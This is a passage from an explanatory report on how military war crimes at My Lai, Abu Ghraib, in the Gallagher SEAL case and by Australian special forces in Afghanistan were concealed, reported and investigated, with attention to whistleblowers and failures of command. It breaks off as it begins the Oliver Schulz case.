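Henderson interviewed Thompson on the morning of 18 March. Colburn and another pilot testified that Henderson had interviewed them too, but Henderson claimed to have spoken only to Thompson, for a few minutes. He took no sworn statements, and somebody later destroyed the notebook he had used. Peers thought Henderson may have realised then that the two generals did not know how many people had died. Peers judged the investigation a pretence from that point on.

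Henderson questioned Medina and accepted his account of shooting the woman, but Henderson testified that Medina's explanation of the other civilian deaths left him suspicious. That afternoon Henderson stopped 30 to 40 of Medina's men as they got off their helicopters, praised their performance and asked whether any of them knew of civilians being killed. When nobody spoke, he pointed to individuals, who answered "No, sir". One sergeant said "no comment", and Henderson did not ask him why. Henderson sent nobody to the hamlet. By about 20 March he was telling Koster that artillery or helicopter fire had killed 20 civilians and that only Thompson claimed to have seen anything wrong.

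Thompson also went outside his own chain of command. He told Carl Creswell, the chaplain who was preparing him for confirmation, and Creswell told the division's senior chaplain, Lieutenant Colonel Lewis. For about three weeks Creswell pressed Lewis, who assured him that an investigation was under way. Lewis had raised the matter informally with staff officers about ten days after hearing of it, as he usually did with rumours. Peers called the idea of investigating a war crime through chaplains "preposterous". Lewis had no power to order an investigation, and everyone he approached worked for Koster or Henderson.

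Meanwhile, others altered or withheld the record. Barker's staff logged 69 Viet Cong dead in the middle of the hamlet, but the brigade's log placed the bodies 600 metres away and attributed the deaths to artillery. The Peers report excerpt on Famous Trials says that nobody could establish exactly what passed between the two headquarters, because Barker had died and other officers refused to testify or claimed to remember nothing. Barker's own report of 28 March described a hard-fought battle and omitted civilian casualties. A brigade reporter who had watched the killings wrote a false story, and the photographer with him withheld his pictures. Medina advised Michael Bernhardt, a soldier who had refused to take part, not to write to his congressman.

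### What Vietnamese officials reported

Villagers from Son My brought the news to the market in the district town, where the exiled village chief collected their accounts. On 11 April the district chief wrote to his superior that an American unit had assembled and shot more than 400 people in one hamlet and killed 90 in another. He called it an act of insane violence, if true. He sent copies to American advisers, who passed on what they heard only to the division and brigade responsible. Viet Cong propaganda gave a similar total, 500, which made it easier for officers to dismiss the district chief's report as propaganda too.

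Koster told Henderson to put his earlier findings in writing. In the two-page report, dated 24 April, Henderson did not mention Thompson or any other airman, denied that soldiers had gathered and shot civilians, and blamed the allegation on enemy propaganda.

| Source | Date in 1968 | Civilian deaths | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airmen, to Watke | 16 March, around noon | Over 100 | Needless killing by soldiers |
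| Barker, to Henderson | 16 March, afternoon | 12 to 14 | None |
| Medina, to Koster | 16 March, about 3:30 pm | 20 to 28 | Artillery and helicopter fire |
| Barker, to Henderson | 16 March, evening | 20 | Artillery and helicopter fire |
| Village chief, to district chief | 22 March | 570 | An American operation |
| District chief, to province chief | 11 April | Over 490 | Soldiers assembled and shot people in one hamlet |
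| Henderson, to Koster | 24 April | 20 | Artillery and crossfire |

Koster testified that he found the two-page report unacceptable and ordered a formal investigation, which he and Henderson both said Barker had carried out. According to the Peers report on Famous Trials, Henderson claimed that Barker's report included 15 to 20 written witness statements. Nobody has found Barker's report, and Peers concluded that it had never existed. Investigators could not question Barker, who had died in a helicopter crash in June 1968.

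### Ridenhour's letter

Ron Ridenhour served as a helicopter door gunner in Henderson's brigade but was not at My Lai. In late April 1968 a friend from training, "Butch" Gruver, told him that Medina's company had wiped out a village the soldiers called "Pinkville". Ridenhour did not quite believe it, and over the next seven months he sought out others who had been there. Michael Terry and William Doherty confirmed the story and said they had killed wounded villagers before eating lunch. Sergeant Larry La Croix said he had seen a lieutenant shoot three groups of people. Bernhardt described how he had refused to take part and what Medina had advised him afterwards.

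Ridenhour left the Army in December. According to Time's *My Lai*, friends told him to forget about it. On 29 March 1969 he wrote a letter of about 2,000 words setting out who had told him what, with names, ranks and units. He also gave the village's map coordinates, as the ABA Journal's *Sept. 5, 1969* notes. He admitted he did not know for certain what had happened and asked for a public investigation. He had considered writing to newspapers but thought Congress was the proper place to start.

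Ridenhour sent copies of his letter to President Nixon, the Secretaries of State, Defense and the Army, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and 23 members of Congress, according to an Army investigator's account in American Heritage. The Daily Beast's *How a Military Whistleblower Changed American History* puts the number of members at 30, which may be a rounded count of all the recipients. Representative Morris Udall of Arizona, Ridenhour's home state, urged the House Armed Services Committee to press the Pentagon. The decisive response inside the Army came from General William Westmoreland, the chief of staff, who sent a copy to the inspector general's office with orders to investigate. The office formally opened the case on 23 April. The Army charged Lieutenant William Calley in September, and in November the reporter Seymour Hersh made the massacre public.

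Thompson's evidence was first-hand and Ridenhour's was second-hand, but everyone who handled Thompson's report in 1968 belonged to the division whose troops he had accused. Putting the accusation in writing was not enough. The district chief had written a letter that included figures, and the Americans who received it sent the matter back to the same division. Ridenhour wrote to many people above and outside the division, so an official who buried his copy could not know whether another recipient would act on it. He was also a civilian by then, so no commander could order him to keep quiet.

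The letter's detail also mattered because it gave the inspector general's staff a list of soldiers to question, and none of them had to come forward alone. The inspectors also found Thompson, who picked Calley out of a line-up on 13 June. His 1968 report had not led to an investigation, but it made him an important witness once one began. Ridenhour told Time, "The shocking thing is not that I wrote, but that there weren't other letters."

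### The Peers inquiry

In November 1969 Westmoreland and the Secretary of the Army asked Peers to find out whether anyone had suppressed information about My Lai. His team, which included two civilian lawyers, questioned 399 witnesses in Washington and Vietnam between early December and early March. The testimony fills about 20,000 pages in the Department of the Army's records. Six officers who had held key positions exercised their right to remain silent.

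Peers found that officers at every level from company to division helped conceal the massacre, some deliberately and some not. He judged Henderson the most harshly, for setting out to deceive his own commander. Barker and at least one of his staff officers "may have conspired" to mislead higher headquarters, according to the findings on Famous Trials. Koster and Young probably thought they were withholding news of 20 to 28 accidental deaths, which helps explain their conduct but does not excuse it. If they had reported even those deaths, as the rules required, someone outside the division could have asked how the people had died.

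The inquiry named 28 officers and two enlisted men who had failed to report what they knew or had suppressed it. The Army charged 16 of the 30, dropped the charges against 12 and tried four. It convicted only Calley, of murder. Of the 14 it never charged, seven were civilians and four were dead. Henderson was the only officer tried for the cover-up, and a court-martial acquitted him in December 1971. The Army dropped its charges against Koster "in the interests of justice", then demoted him to brigadier general, withdrew a medal and censured him.

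Goldstein and colleagues argue that weak cases and rules of evidence cannot explain this record, and they propose a body outside the military to investigate and prosecute war crimes. The cases were difficult to prosecute because Barker was dead, witnesses contradicted one another, and the officers Peers named had not been able to cross-examine their accusers. But these problems were a reason to test the evidence at trial. By dropping the case against Koster, the Army ensured that no court would decide whether he had concealed the massacre.

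Westmoreland had an interest in the outcome as well. He had commanded American forces in Vietnam in March 1968, so the congratulations to the division had come from his headquarters. The Nation argues that the inquiry protected him. Peers found that the allegations had never left the division, which would clear Westmoreland of knowing about them, but Westmoreland had helped to commission the inquiry. The Army kept the report secret until November 1974, the month the Department of Defense issued its first directive on the law of war.

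### What happened to Thompson

In 1968 the Army gave Thompson the Distinguished Flying Cross for rescuing the child. The citation described the rescue as taking place amid intense crossfire, and Thompson threw the medal away. Peers noted that statements supporting the crew's awards described enemy fire for which there was no evidence, and that Watke and Holladay had signed or endorsed some of those statements.

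Thompson testified for the Army's investigators and before Congress. Mendel Rivers, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, thought Thompson deserved punishment for turning guns on American troops. Fellow officers shunned him, and strangers sent him death threats. According to a bibliography at Clemson University, the 2014 edition of Trent Angers's biography, *The Forgotten Hero of My Lai*, describes how Nixon and influential committee members worked to sabotage the prosecutions.

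On 6 March 1998, almost thirty years after the massacre, the Army honoured the crew for what they had actually done. It awarded the Soldier's Medal, its highest award for bravery that does not involve fighting an enemy, to Thompson, Colburn and, posthumously, Andreotta, who had died in combat three weeks after My Lai.

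## What happened to those who reported Abu Ghraib and the SEAL platoon chief?

Joseph Darby, the Army reservist who reported the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, could not return to his home town and spent almost six months under armed guard. Navy SEALs accused their platoon chief, Edward Gallagher, of murder, but a court-martial acquitted him of murder and President Trump restored his rank. Both reports got further than Hugh Thompson's had in 1968 because they reached criminal investigators outside the unit. Darby's report reached them within about a month of his finding the evidence, while the SEALs' took almost a year. Only Darby had photographs of the crimes themselves.

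### Darby and the two CDs

In late 2003 Darby was a specialist doing office work in the 372nd Military Police Company, a reserve unit from Maryland that guarded detainees at Abu Ghraib, a large prison near Baghdad. He wanted scenic pictures to send home, so he asked Charles Graner, a guard who took a lot of photographs, and Graner gave him two CDs. Darby described what was on them in CBS News' *Exposing The Truth Of Abu Ghraib* (2006). After some views of Iraq, he saw a pyramid of naked men. He laughed because he thought they were American soldiers fooling around. The next picture showed Graner and another guard standing behind the pile, and he realised that the men were prisoners.

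Darby kept the pictures for three weeks, according to *Blowing The Whistle* (2018), or for about a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soldier 'Bewildered' Over Abuse* (2004). "These people were my friends," he testified. In mid-January 2004 he gave a copy to the Army's Criminal Investigation Division with an unsigned letter. The Los Angeles Times reported that he slipped it under the investigators' door near midnight. Darby told CBS that he delivered it himself, claiming that someone had left it in his office. An investigator who didn't believe this story came to see him within 45 minutes. The investigator promised to keep his name secret, and Darby explained where the pictures had come from.

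Darby told CBS that he wanted to stay anonymous because he expected his friends to call him a rat, and he knew that the people in the pictures would go to prison. He did not mention fearing his officers, but his superiors would have been a poor choice to report to. The Army's inquiry later found that a platoon sergeant in his company had watched a soldier stamp on detainees' bare hands and feet and had not reported it. It also found that the battalion's operations officer had not reported seeing a soldier throw a detainee off the back of a truck.

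The investigators began rounding up the suspects immediately, but the Army left them on the base for almost a month, still armed. Darby slept alone in a room that anyone could enter, with his hand on a cocked pistol under his pillow.

### Named on television

CBS broadcast some of the photographs that spring. An article in The New Yorker identified Darby, but nobody in Iraq seemed to notice. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld then testified before Congress and praised those who had done their duty, naming "Specialist Joseph Darby" first. Darby was watching over lunch in a mess hall full of soldiers. He said everyone in his unit knew within four hours.

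According to *Blowing The Whistle*, Darby is sure that Rumsfeld named him on purpose. Rumsfeld may have assumed the name was already public, since a magazine had printed it. Either way, by naming Darby, Rumsfeld broke the promise made by the investigator, who worked in his department.

The soldiers around Darby took the news better than he had feared, and some supported him. But people in his home town of Cumberland, Maryland, held a vigil for his unit that included the accused guards and left Darby out. The head of the local veterans' post, speaking for himself, told CBS that Darby was a rat and "borderline traitor" who had put the enemy above his friends. Callers threatened his wife, Bernadette, and relatives on both sides of the family turned against the couple.

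The Army flew Darby out of Iraq ahead of his unit. He left at his own request, according to an Associated Press report on Fox News, though he told CBS that his commander called him in one night and gave him an hour's notice. When he landed in the United States, an officer told him that he could probably never go home. The Army had assessed his town and concluded that someone could shoot into his house from the road. Federal law forbids reprisals by a soldier's superiors, but it did not protect him from his neighbours. Darby and his wife moved to an Army base, where they could not go to a restaurant without six armed guards.

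Darby testified against Graner, and six of the seven accused guards went to prison. Caroline Kennedy and Senator Ted Kennedy gave Darby an award for courage. He left the Army in 2006 and settled somewhere he would not disclose. He told CBS that he would report the guards again and was glad Graner had given him the CDs, because someone else might have kept quiet.

### General Taguba's inquiry

On 19 January 2004, within a week of Darby's report, the American commander in Iraq, Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, asked for an investigation of the brigade that ran the prison. Major General Antonio Taguba investigated and reported in March. In the U.S. Army's *Article 15-6 Investigation of the 800th Military Police Brigade*, he found that guards had committed "sadistic, blatant, and wanton criminal abuses" between October and December 2003. They had beaten detainees, kept them naked for days,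 forced them into sexual poses for the camera and used dogs to terrify them. They had stood one man on a box with a bag over his head and wires attached to him to simulate electric torture.

Taguba also found that interrogators from military intelligence and other government agencies had asked the guards to prepare detainees for questioning. Sergeant Javal Davis, one of the suspects, recalled requests such as "Loosen this guy up for us." Davis did not report the abuse to his superiors because he assumed somebody would have spoken up if it broke the rules, and because military intelligence seemed to approve. His battalion had received no training in detention work before it went to Iraq, and very little on the Geneva Conventions. The lack of training may explain why guards were unsure about taking away a prisoner's mattress, but a person of ordinary sense needs no training to recognise that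 most of what the photographs showed was wrong.

In May 2003, soldiers from another company had already reported that four members of this battalion had kicked and beaten detainees at Camp Bucca, a prison camp in southern Iraq. Criminal investigators confirmed the report and the Army charged the four. But Taguba found no evidence that the brigade commander, Brigadier General Janis Karpinski, had then reminded her soldiers of the rules or ordered any corrective training. She left the battalion's commander in charge of the guards at Abu Ghraib, although she had doubts about him and had once sent him to Kuwait for two weeks to relieve the pressure on him.

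Outsiders did not stop the abuse either. Major General Donald Ryder, the Army's senior military policeman, toured Iraq's prisons with a team of experts in October and November 2003. He reported that no military police unit was purposely using improper practices, although much of the abuse at Abu Ghraib happened during or close to his tour. ICRC delegates visited the prison that October and protested at finding detainees naked in dark cells, but the abuse continued. Darby told CBS that Graner ran the posing and picture-taking on the night shift, when he and his friends were alone with the prisoners, so a visiting inspector was unlikely to see it.

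Taguba recommended reprimands for 12 people, including two civilian contractors, and wanted Karpinski relieved of her command. She blamed military intelligence, whose colonel took charge of the base on 19 November. Taguba found that interrogators had asked for harsh treatment, which partly supports her, but nearly every witness dated the worst abuse to late October and early November, before the colonel took charge. The Army Inspector General's *Alleged Improprieties by BG Janis Karpinski* upheld the accusation that she had neglected her duty, but not that she had misled Taguba or disobeyed an order. President George W. Bush demoted her to colonel in 2005, and the Army punished nobody of higher rank.

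Some senior officers preferred not to know the details. According to Scoop's *How Antonio Taguba became a Abu Ghraib casualty*, Taguba urged one lieutenant general to look at the photographs, but the general refused, asking "what do you do with that information, once you know what they show?" Under the law of command responsibility, a commander who knows about a crime must act on it.

### What the SEALs reported

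In 2017 Gallagher was the senior enlisted man in Alpha Platoon of SEAL Team 7, a Navy commando unit. The platoon went to Mosul that year to advise Iraqi troops fighting Islamic State. Pulse Uganda's *Navy SEALs Were Warned Against Reporting Their Chief for War Crimes*, a reprint of an April 2019 New York Times article, describes the Navy's confidential 439-page investigation report on what happened there.

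In early May, Iraqi soldiers brought the platoon a wounded Islamic State fighter in his teens. Two SEALs told investigators that a medic was treating him when Gallagher walked up and stabbed him several times in the neck and once in the chest. Minutes later, Gallagher and the platoon's officer, Lieutenant Jacob Portier, gathered the men around the body for photographs and Gallagher's re-enlistment ceremony. Snipers said that in two other incidents Gallagher shot a girl walking by the river and an unarmed old man. Other men said he fired rockets and a heavy machine gun into neighbourhoods with no visible target. Gallagher denied all of it. His family and lawyers said that subordinates who could not meet his standards had invented the accusations to get rid of him.

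The men said they told Portier about the stabbing that night and raised it again during the deployment, but he did nothing. Portier had trained under Gallagher, and the men thought he idolised Gallagher. Portier had also helped stage the ceremony, so any investigation of the prisoner's death would have raised questions about him too.

The platoon met to discuss keeping Gallagher away from anyone he could hurt. Joshua Vriens, a sniper, wanted to confront him but feared that Gallagher would drop him from missions and replace him with someone easier to manipulate. "So I worked for him and I kept my mouth shut," he told investigators, according to another New York Times article, reprinted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

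The platoon returned to California in August 2017. Its members said they spoke repeatedly to Portier's superior, Lieutenant Commander Robert Breisch, and to two senior enlisted men, who told them to "decompress" and "let it go". In March 2018 seven of them called a private meeting with Breisch and one of the enlisted men, Master Chief Brian Alazzawi, and asked for a formal investigation. According to the Navy's report, Breisch told them they were free to report the killings but that the Navy might take away their SEAL badges. Alazzawi warned that an investigation of Gallagher could bring down many other SEALs. One of the seven took the message to be "Stop talking about it."

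Breisch and Alazzawi disputed this. They told investigators that they first heard of the alleged crimes at the March meeting and had encouraged anyone who had witnessed a crime to go to Navy investigators. Even by their account, Breisch knew of an alleged murder by March, and Department of Defense rules required him to report it immediately. The Naval Criminal Investigative Service did not receive a formal report until April, after the seven threatened to go to the Navy's top commanders and the press.

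Gallagher soon heard about the meeting. He texted a fellow chief that "good team guys" should "pass the word on those traitors". A few days after the meeting, he received a Bronze Star for valour in Iraq. The Navy arrested him in September and held him until the end of March 2019, citing his messages as attempts to intimidate witnesses. Trump then announced on Twitter that Gallagher would move to less restrictive confinement, after 40 Republican members of Congress had asked for his release.

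The Navy also charged Portier with destroying evidence and failing to report the killing. He pleaded not guilty, and the Navy dropped the case after Gallagher's trial. It charged none of the other senior SEALs who, according to the investigation report, had known about the allegations.

### The trial

Gallagher's court-martial opened in San Diego in June 2019. Watson (2019), in *Navy SEAL Gallagher cleared of most charges*, reports that prosecutors had tracked the defence lawyers' emails to find out who was leaking to the press. The lead prosecutor was removed from the case over this before the trial, and the judge reduced the maximum sentence for murder from life without parole to life with parole.

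The prosecution relied on Gallagher's messages and pictures as well as his men's testimony. One photograph showed him holding the dead prisoner up by the hair with a knife in his other hand. He had sent a picture of the body to a friend with the message "got him with my hunting knife". Seven members of the platoon testified that they had seen him commit war crimes, and two testified they had seen no sign of any.

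The defence said the photograph and the message were dark humour and called the case a mutiny by junior SEALs. It repeatedly reminded the panel that there was no body, no forensic evidence and no blood on the knife. An Iraqi general who had handed over the prisoner testified that Gallagher did not stab the prisoner. A Marine sergeant who had moved the body to take his own trophy picture testified that he saw no stab wounds on the neck.

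One of the prosecution's own witnesses, SEAL medic Corey Scott, did the most damage to its case. He testified that he saw Gallagher stab the prisoner under the collarbone at least once, according to KPAX (2019). Under cross-examination he said that he had seen no blood afterwards, and that he himself had killed the prisoner by covering the breathing tube with his thumb. He said he did it out of mercy because he feared Iraqi forces would torture the boy. Scott had never told investigators or prosecutors this. He testified under immunity, so he could confess to the killing without being tried for it.

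Scott risked little by confessing because he had immunity, but that doesn't show the confession was false. The confession also cannot explain the whole verdict, because the panel could have believed Scott entirely and still convicted Gallagher of attempted murder for the stabbing. A conviction on any charge required the votes of five of the seven members. On 2 July the panel acquitted Gallagher of murder, attempted murder, shooting at civilians, discouraging his men from reporting him and retaliating against those who did. The prosecution had not proved these charges to enough of the panel, which does not mean that the seven SEALs had lied.

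The panel convicted Gallagher only of posing for photographs with the body, which his lawyers had admitted from the start. The maximum penalty was four months' confinement, according to Courthouse News, and he had already served more than six. He was also demoted from chief to petty officer first class.

### The president intervenes

On 15 November 2019, Trump ordered the Navy to restore Gallagher's rank and pardoned two Army officers, Clint Lorance and Mathew Golsteyn. Task & Purpose reported that Pete Hegseth, then a Fox News contributor and later Defense Secretary, had announced eleven days earlier that Trump was expected to intervene.

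Lorance had ordered his soldiers to fire on three men with a motorcycle in Afghanistan in 2012, and two of the men died. Two of his soldiers testified that the men posed no threat, according to The DePaulia's *Trump pardons soldiers accused of war crimes*. A court-martial convicted him of second-degree murder, and he had served six years of a 19-year sentence. Golsteyn had admitted killing a suspected Taliban bomb maker in 2010 and was awaiting trial for it.

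The White House announced the three decisions together. It said Lorance had put the lives of American troops first in difficult circumstances, and that after almost a decade of inquiries, justice called for a quick end to Golsteyn's case. It said the president's general reason was that he wanted soldiers who have to fight for the country to have "the confidence to fight" (UPI, 2019).

Critics replied that the decisions would undermine military justice and show that the United States tolerated battlefield atrocities (Ali, 2019, *Trump pardons Army officers, restores Navy SEAL's rank in war crimes cases*). Senior Pentagon officials had objected to the intervention in Gallagher's case for a similar reason.

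The three decisions differ in how much they matter for reporting war crimes. Gallagher's panel had already acquitted him of the serious charges, so Trump only removed the punishment for a photograph. Golsteyn's pardon meant that no court would rule on the killing. Lorance's pardon was the hardest on witnesses, because soldiers had testified against their own officer, the panel had believed them, and the president then freed him. A soldier considering whether to testify against an officer would have reason to wonder whether a conviction would last. The president's argument would be stronger if Lorance had made a split-second mistake under attack, but his own men testified that he had not.

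The Navy then began a review that could have taken away Gallagher's Trident pin, the badge that identifies a SEAL. Trump stopped it, and Gallagher retired at the end of November with the pin and full honours. Navy Secretary Richard Spencer lost his job over the dispute. Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he had lost confidence in Spencer for privately offering the White House a deal on the pin. Rear Admiral Collin Green, the SEALs' commander, had told his force in writing that it had "a problem". He left his post in 2020 after Trump thwarted his attempts to hold Gallagher accountable, according to The Intercept (2022).

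By December 2019, three of the SEALs who had testified had left the Navy. Craig Miller, who had described the stabbing to investigators, had become a chief himself. Others were still in the SEAL teams, some on classified assignments. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette noted that none had reported retaliation, though some feared that coming forward had hurt their careers. Gallagher started a clothing business, visited Trump at his Florida resort, and mocked the witnesses on Fox News and social media, Miller most of all.

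### What the evidence proved

Seven SEALs testified at Gallagher's trial that they had seen him commit crimes. Darby had seen no abuse himself, since he never worked on the cell block where it happened. His report still led to far more convictions, in large part because of the physical evidence.

| | Abu Ghraib | Mosul |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Photographs and videos of guards abusing prisoners | Photographs of Gallagher with the body; a helmet camera filmed the prisoner's arrival, then stopped |
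| Victim | Thirteen detainees gave statements that Taguba found credible | The prisoner was dead, and investigators had no body |
| Suspects | Several confessed in full | Gallagher denied the killing, despite his text message |
| Time before investigators heard | About ten weeks after the worst abuse | About eleven months |

The Abu Ghraib guards had photographed themselves, so nobody had to take Darby's word for what happened, and the defence could not call the case a plot by resentful subordinates. The Mosul photographs showed only Gallagher posing with a corpse, and the panel convicted him only of that.

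Investigators can open a case without photographs, as they did after soldiers reported the beatings at Camp Bucca. But those soldiers came from a different company and reported soon after the event, while the victims were alive to answer questions.

The delay in the SEALs' case probably deprived the prosecution of its best chance of physical evidence. If Portier had forwarded the accusation on the night his men say they made it, investigators could have looked for the body, examined the neck and tested the knife. They might still have found nothing in a city at war, but by April 2018 there was little left to examine. A photograph of the wounds could have settled whether the Marine sergeant or the SEALs remembered correctly.

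Even at Abu Ghraib, the photographs were stronger evidence against the guards than against anyone who had encouraged them, because they didn't identify any interrogator who had asked for the treatment beforehand. Davis told investigators that Graner used to complain that the interrogators never put their requests in writing.

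## How did killings by Australian special forces stay hidden for years?

Australian officers learned almost everything they knew about special forces raids in Afghanistan from the corporals and sergeants who led the patrols. According to an official inquiry under Paul Brereton, a judge and reserve general, a small number of these patrol commanders hid murders of prisoners and civilians between 2009 and 2013. Soldiers planted weapons on bodies, staff officers wrote reports that fitted the rules on opening fire, and investigators disbelieved the Afghans who complained. Brereton's findings, published in November 2020, are not verdicts. Prosecutors have since charged two men, and neither had stood trial by October 2026.

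### Four and a half years of interviews

After Australia's main combat mission ended in 2014, rumours of war crimes spread through Special Operations Command. A sociologist whom the command had hired to study its culture heard them from insiders, who said they had witnessed nothing themselves. In March 2016 the Chief of Army, Angus Campbell, asked the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force (IGADF), an independent official with wide powers to compel evidence, to find out whether the rumours were true. Brereton took charge of the inquiry that May. It covered special forces deployments between 2005 and 2016, and he delivered IGADF's *Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (2020) in October 2020. It was an administrative inquiry, not a criminal investigation, as the Department of Defence's *Afghanistan Inquiry Reform Program* (2024) notes.

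The inquiry had no deadline. Brereton's team interviewed 423 witnesses, some of them for up to three days, and reviewed more than 20,000 documents and 25,000 images. He explained that the inquiry took so long because his team had to persuade a closed community to talk. Some witnesses used the techniques for resisting interrogation that the army had taught them, and the truth often came out only in a second or later interview.

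Witnesses could not refuse to answer on the ground that they might incriminate themselves. In return, no court could use a witness's answers, or any evidence obtained because of them, against him unless he was on trial for lying to the inquiry. The protection covered only the witness, so if a trooper admitted shooting a prisoner on his patrol commander's order, prosecutors could use the admission against the commander but not the trooper.

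Critics thought this protection was too broad and would obstruct prosecutions. Brereton answered that without it, soldiers would probably have stayed silent. He also recommended that police pursue those who had ordered killings before those who had carried them out, because the subordinates would not have become involved without the order. As a result, some men who confessed to killing prisoners will probably never face a court.

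A second complaint was that the inquiry had bullied people. In August 2025 a government agency passed on allegations that the inquiry had misused its powers and harmed witnesses psychologically. IGADF (2026) reports that reviewers examined the evidence, including recordings of the interviews, and rejected the claim of improper coercion. IGADF was examining an inquiry it had set up itself, so the result is unlikely to satisfy the critics.

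### Thirty-nine deaths

Brereton found credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents and cruelly treated two more. He counted 25 current or former members of the forces as perpetrators or accessories, a few on several occasions. Most of the dead were prisoners. None of the cases involved a disputable decision in the heat of battle, and no witness claimed to have misunderstood the rule against killing captives. If the killings happened as witnesses described, every one was manifestly unlawful.

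The inquiry also examined 28 incidents in detail without substantiating the rumours, and dropped another 11 early. It recommended that the Australian Federal Police investigate 19 people.

Before calling information credible, Brereton generally required eyewitness accounts, corroboration, persuasive circumstantial evidence, or strong evidence that the same person had done similar things. This was more than American reporting rules require, but he still compared his findings to reasonable grounds for a supposition. He did not find that any named person had probably committed a crime, let alone that the evidence would convince a jury.

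He also described a practice that soldiers called "blooding". A patrol commander would take a prisoner in a compound the patrol had already secured and direct a junior soldier to shoot him, so that the soldier would have his first kill. The patrol then placed a weapon or radio by the body and agreed on a cover story. The newest member of the patrol might otherwise have been the most likely to report a murder, but after blooding he could not report the killing without confessing to it.

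### How each check failed

Patrols photographed the people they killed and whatever they found on them, which should have allowed headquarters to see whether a dead man had been armed. Some soldiers defeated this check by carrying "throwdowns", such as pistols, grenades, magazines and small radios, to place beside bodies. Brereton thought the practice probably began as a way to avoid questions when a man killed in a lawful shooting turned out to be unarmed. Soldiers later used it to hide murders. By 2012 or 2013 some troop commanders, the junior officers in charge of several patrols, suspected that their men carried throwdowns. They thought the purpose was only to avoid awkward questions, and the photographs could not show otherwise.

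Headquarters also read a written report of each operation to check that the shooting had complied with the rules of engagement, the orders that define when soldiers may open fire. Staff officers wrote these reports in stock phrases that showed compliance, and military lawyers explained what a report needed to contain. For example, the task group interpreted the rules generously for "squirters", people who ran from a compound during a raid, and patrols learned to describe shootings in those terms. Staff embellished reports of lawful shootings too, so a false report did not stand out. They also controlled what went into intelligence reports, which might otherwise have given headquarters a second account to compare. Brereton did not think the staff knew they were concealing crimes, because the patrols had given them false information.

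Troop commanders, who should have been able to notice what was missing from the paperwork, usually watched raids from a distance for sound tactical reasons. In the Special Air Service Regiment (SAS), they were also invariably on their first deployment with the task group. New officers had trained under the sergeants and corporals, who acted as gatekeepers to the regiment's selection course. Officers who tried to regain some control were ostracised, often without support from their own superiors.

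To a junior trooper, the patrol commander was a "demigod" who could make or break his career. The trooper had worked for years to get into the regiment, and refusing what the patrol expected could mark him as a "lemon". The duty to refuse a manifestly unlawful order therefore depended on the soldiers who risked the most by refusing.

Brereton found no consistent pattern of misconduct in the 2nd Commando Regiment, which served in the same task group. He attributed the difference to its officers, who had stayed in practical command of operations. He acknowledged that his team might instead have been less successful in breaking the commandos' silence.

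Afghans could complain even if no soldier was willing to talk, and a complaint could lead to a "quick assessment" by an officer and then to a fuller inquiry. But the assessing officers tended to presume that villagers were spreading insurgent propaganda or wanted compensation, much as American officers had dismissed the district chief's letter after My Lai. They generally saw their job as collecting evidence to refute a complaint. The officers who ran the fuller inquiries were not suspicious enough and lacked the skills to investigate what amounted to murder, and many of the soldiers they questioned had reasons to lie. The Strategist, an Australian defence policy site, argues that the command then used these inconclusive inquiries to deny that it had a problem.

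Soldiers who objected were the last check. Campbell wrote in his 2016 letter that special forces units had deliberately undermined, isolated and removed people who tried to deal with the rumoured crimes. He also wrote that commanders and legal officers at several levels had failed to report or investigate the stories, even though defence policy required it. Campbell was passing on concerns he had not yet tested, but Brereton's account of the ostracised troop commanders supports part of what he wrote.

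### Where Brereton placed the blame

Brereton held that responsibility lay "overwhelmingly" with the patrol commanders. He thought blaming poor leadership above them would have been easier but a gross distortion. He found no evidence that any officer from troop commander upwards knew of the murders or was recklessly indifferent to them. Under Australian law, a commander is criminally liable for subordinates' war crimes only if he knew of them or was reckless.

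He also concluded that these officers had not failed to take reasonable steps. He reasoned that few people would have imagined elite soldiers murdering prisoners, and that the Australian Army deliberately leaves subordinates to decide how to carry out a mission. The national headquarters in the Middle East, Joint Task Force 633, did not have operational command of the special forces. When allegations reached it and the headquarters in Australia, officers there persistently tried to find out what had happened, but soldiers deceived them.

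Brereton held the commanders of the troops, squadrons and task groups morally responsible, because they had accepted lower standards, failed to question what patrols told them and sanitised reports. He put even more blame on some officers who had commanded the SAS at home, for encouraging a "warrior culture" and the clique of sergeants and corporals who spread it.

This reasoning is weakest on the throwdowns, the weapons planted on bodies. An officer who suspects that his men plant weapons knows he cannot trust their photographs, and an obvious reasonable step is to ask what else the photographs have been used to hide. Brereton answers that officers understood the practice as a way to avoid questions about lawful shootings, and that its use to hide unlawful ones is plain only in hindsight. That may be enough to clear a young lieutenant of a crime, but it is a poor reason to clear everyone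 above the patrols of failing to take steps that might have exposed the killings.

Campbell, by then Chief of the Defence Force, was harsher than Brereton when he released the report. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter quotes him as saying that not correcting the special forces' culture was "a failure of unit and higher command". His own position was awkward because he had commanded Joint Task Force 633 in 2011. The Afghanistan Inquiry Implementation Oversight Panel (2024), which monitored the military's response, described lasting anger among special forces soldiers that senior officers had not publicly accepted some responsibility.

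In June 2021 the Inspector-General commissioned a second report, on the special forces' culture and its links to command. Patrick (2026), in *Army brass ducks for cover as Afghan command dodges accountability*, writes that the Department of Defence is refusing to release it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether this closer study confirmed Brereton's view of the senior officers.

### The medals

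Brereton recommended reviewing the distinguished service awards of officers who had commanded the troops, squadrons and task groups involved. He found it difficult to see how any of them could keep such an award in good conscience. To mark collective responsibility, he also wanted to revoke the Meritorious Unit Citation, which honours everyone who served in the task group.

Peter Dutton, then defence minister, rejected the collective penalty in 2021 and let the soldiers keep the citation. His successor, Richard Marles, confirmed this in September 2024 and announced that a small number of commanders would lose their individual awards. Marles's decision on individual awards did not cover officers above the task group, so Campbell kept the Distinguished Service Cross he had received for commanding Joint Task Force 633.

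### Oliver Schulz

In May 2012 an SAS patrol looking for a bomb-maker came across Dad Mohammad in a wheat field in Uruzgan province, and a soldier shot him dead. Mohammad's father complained to the Australian military that his son had been shot in the head, according to TRT World's *Australian soldier charged of killing an unarmed Afghan freed on bail*. Military investigators accepted the soldiers' account and concluded that the shooting was self-defence.

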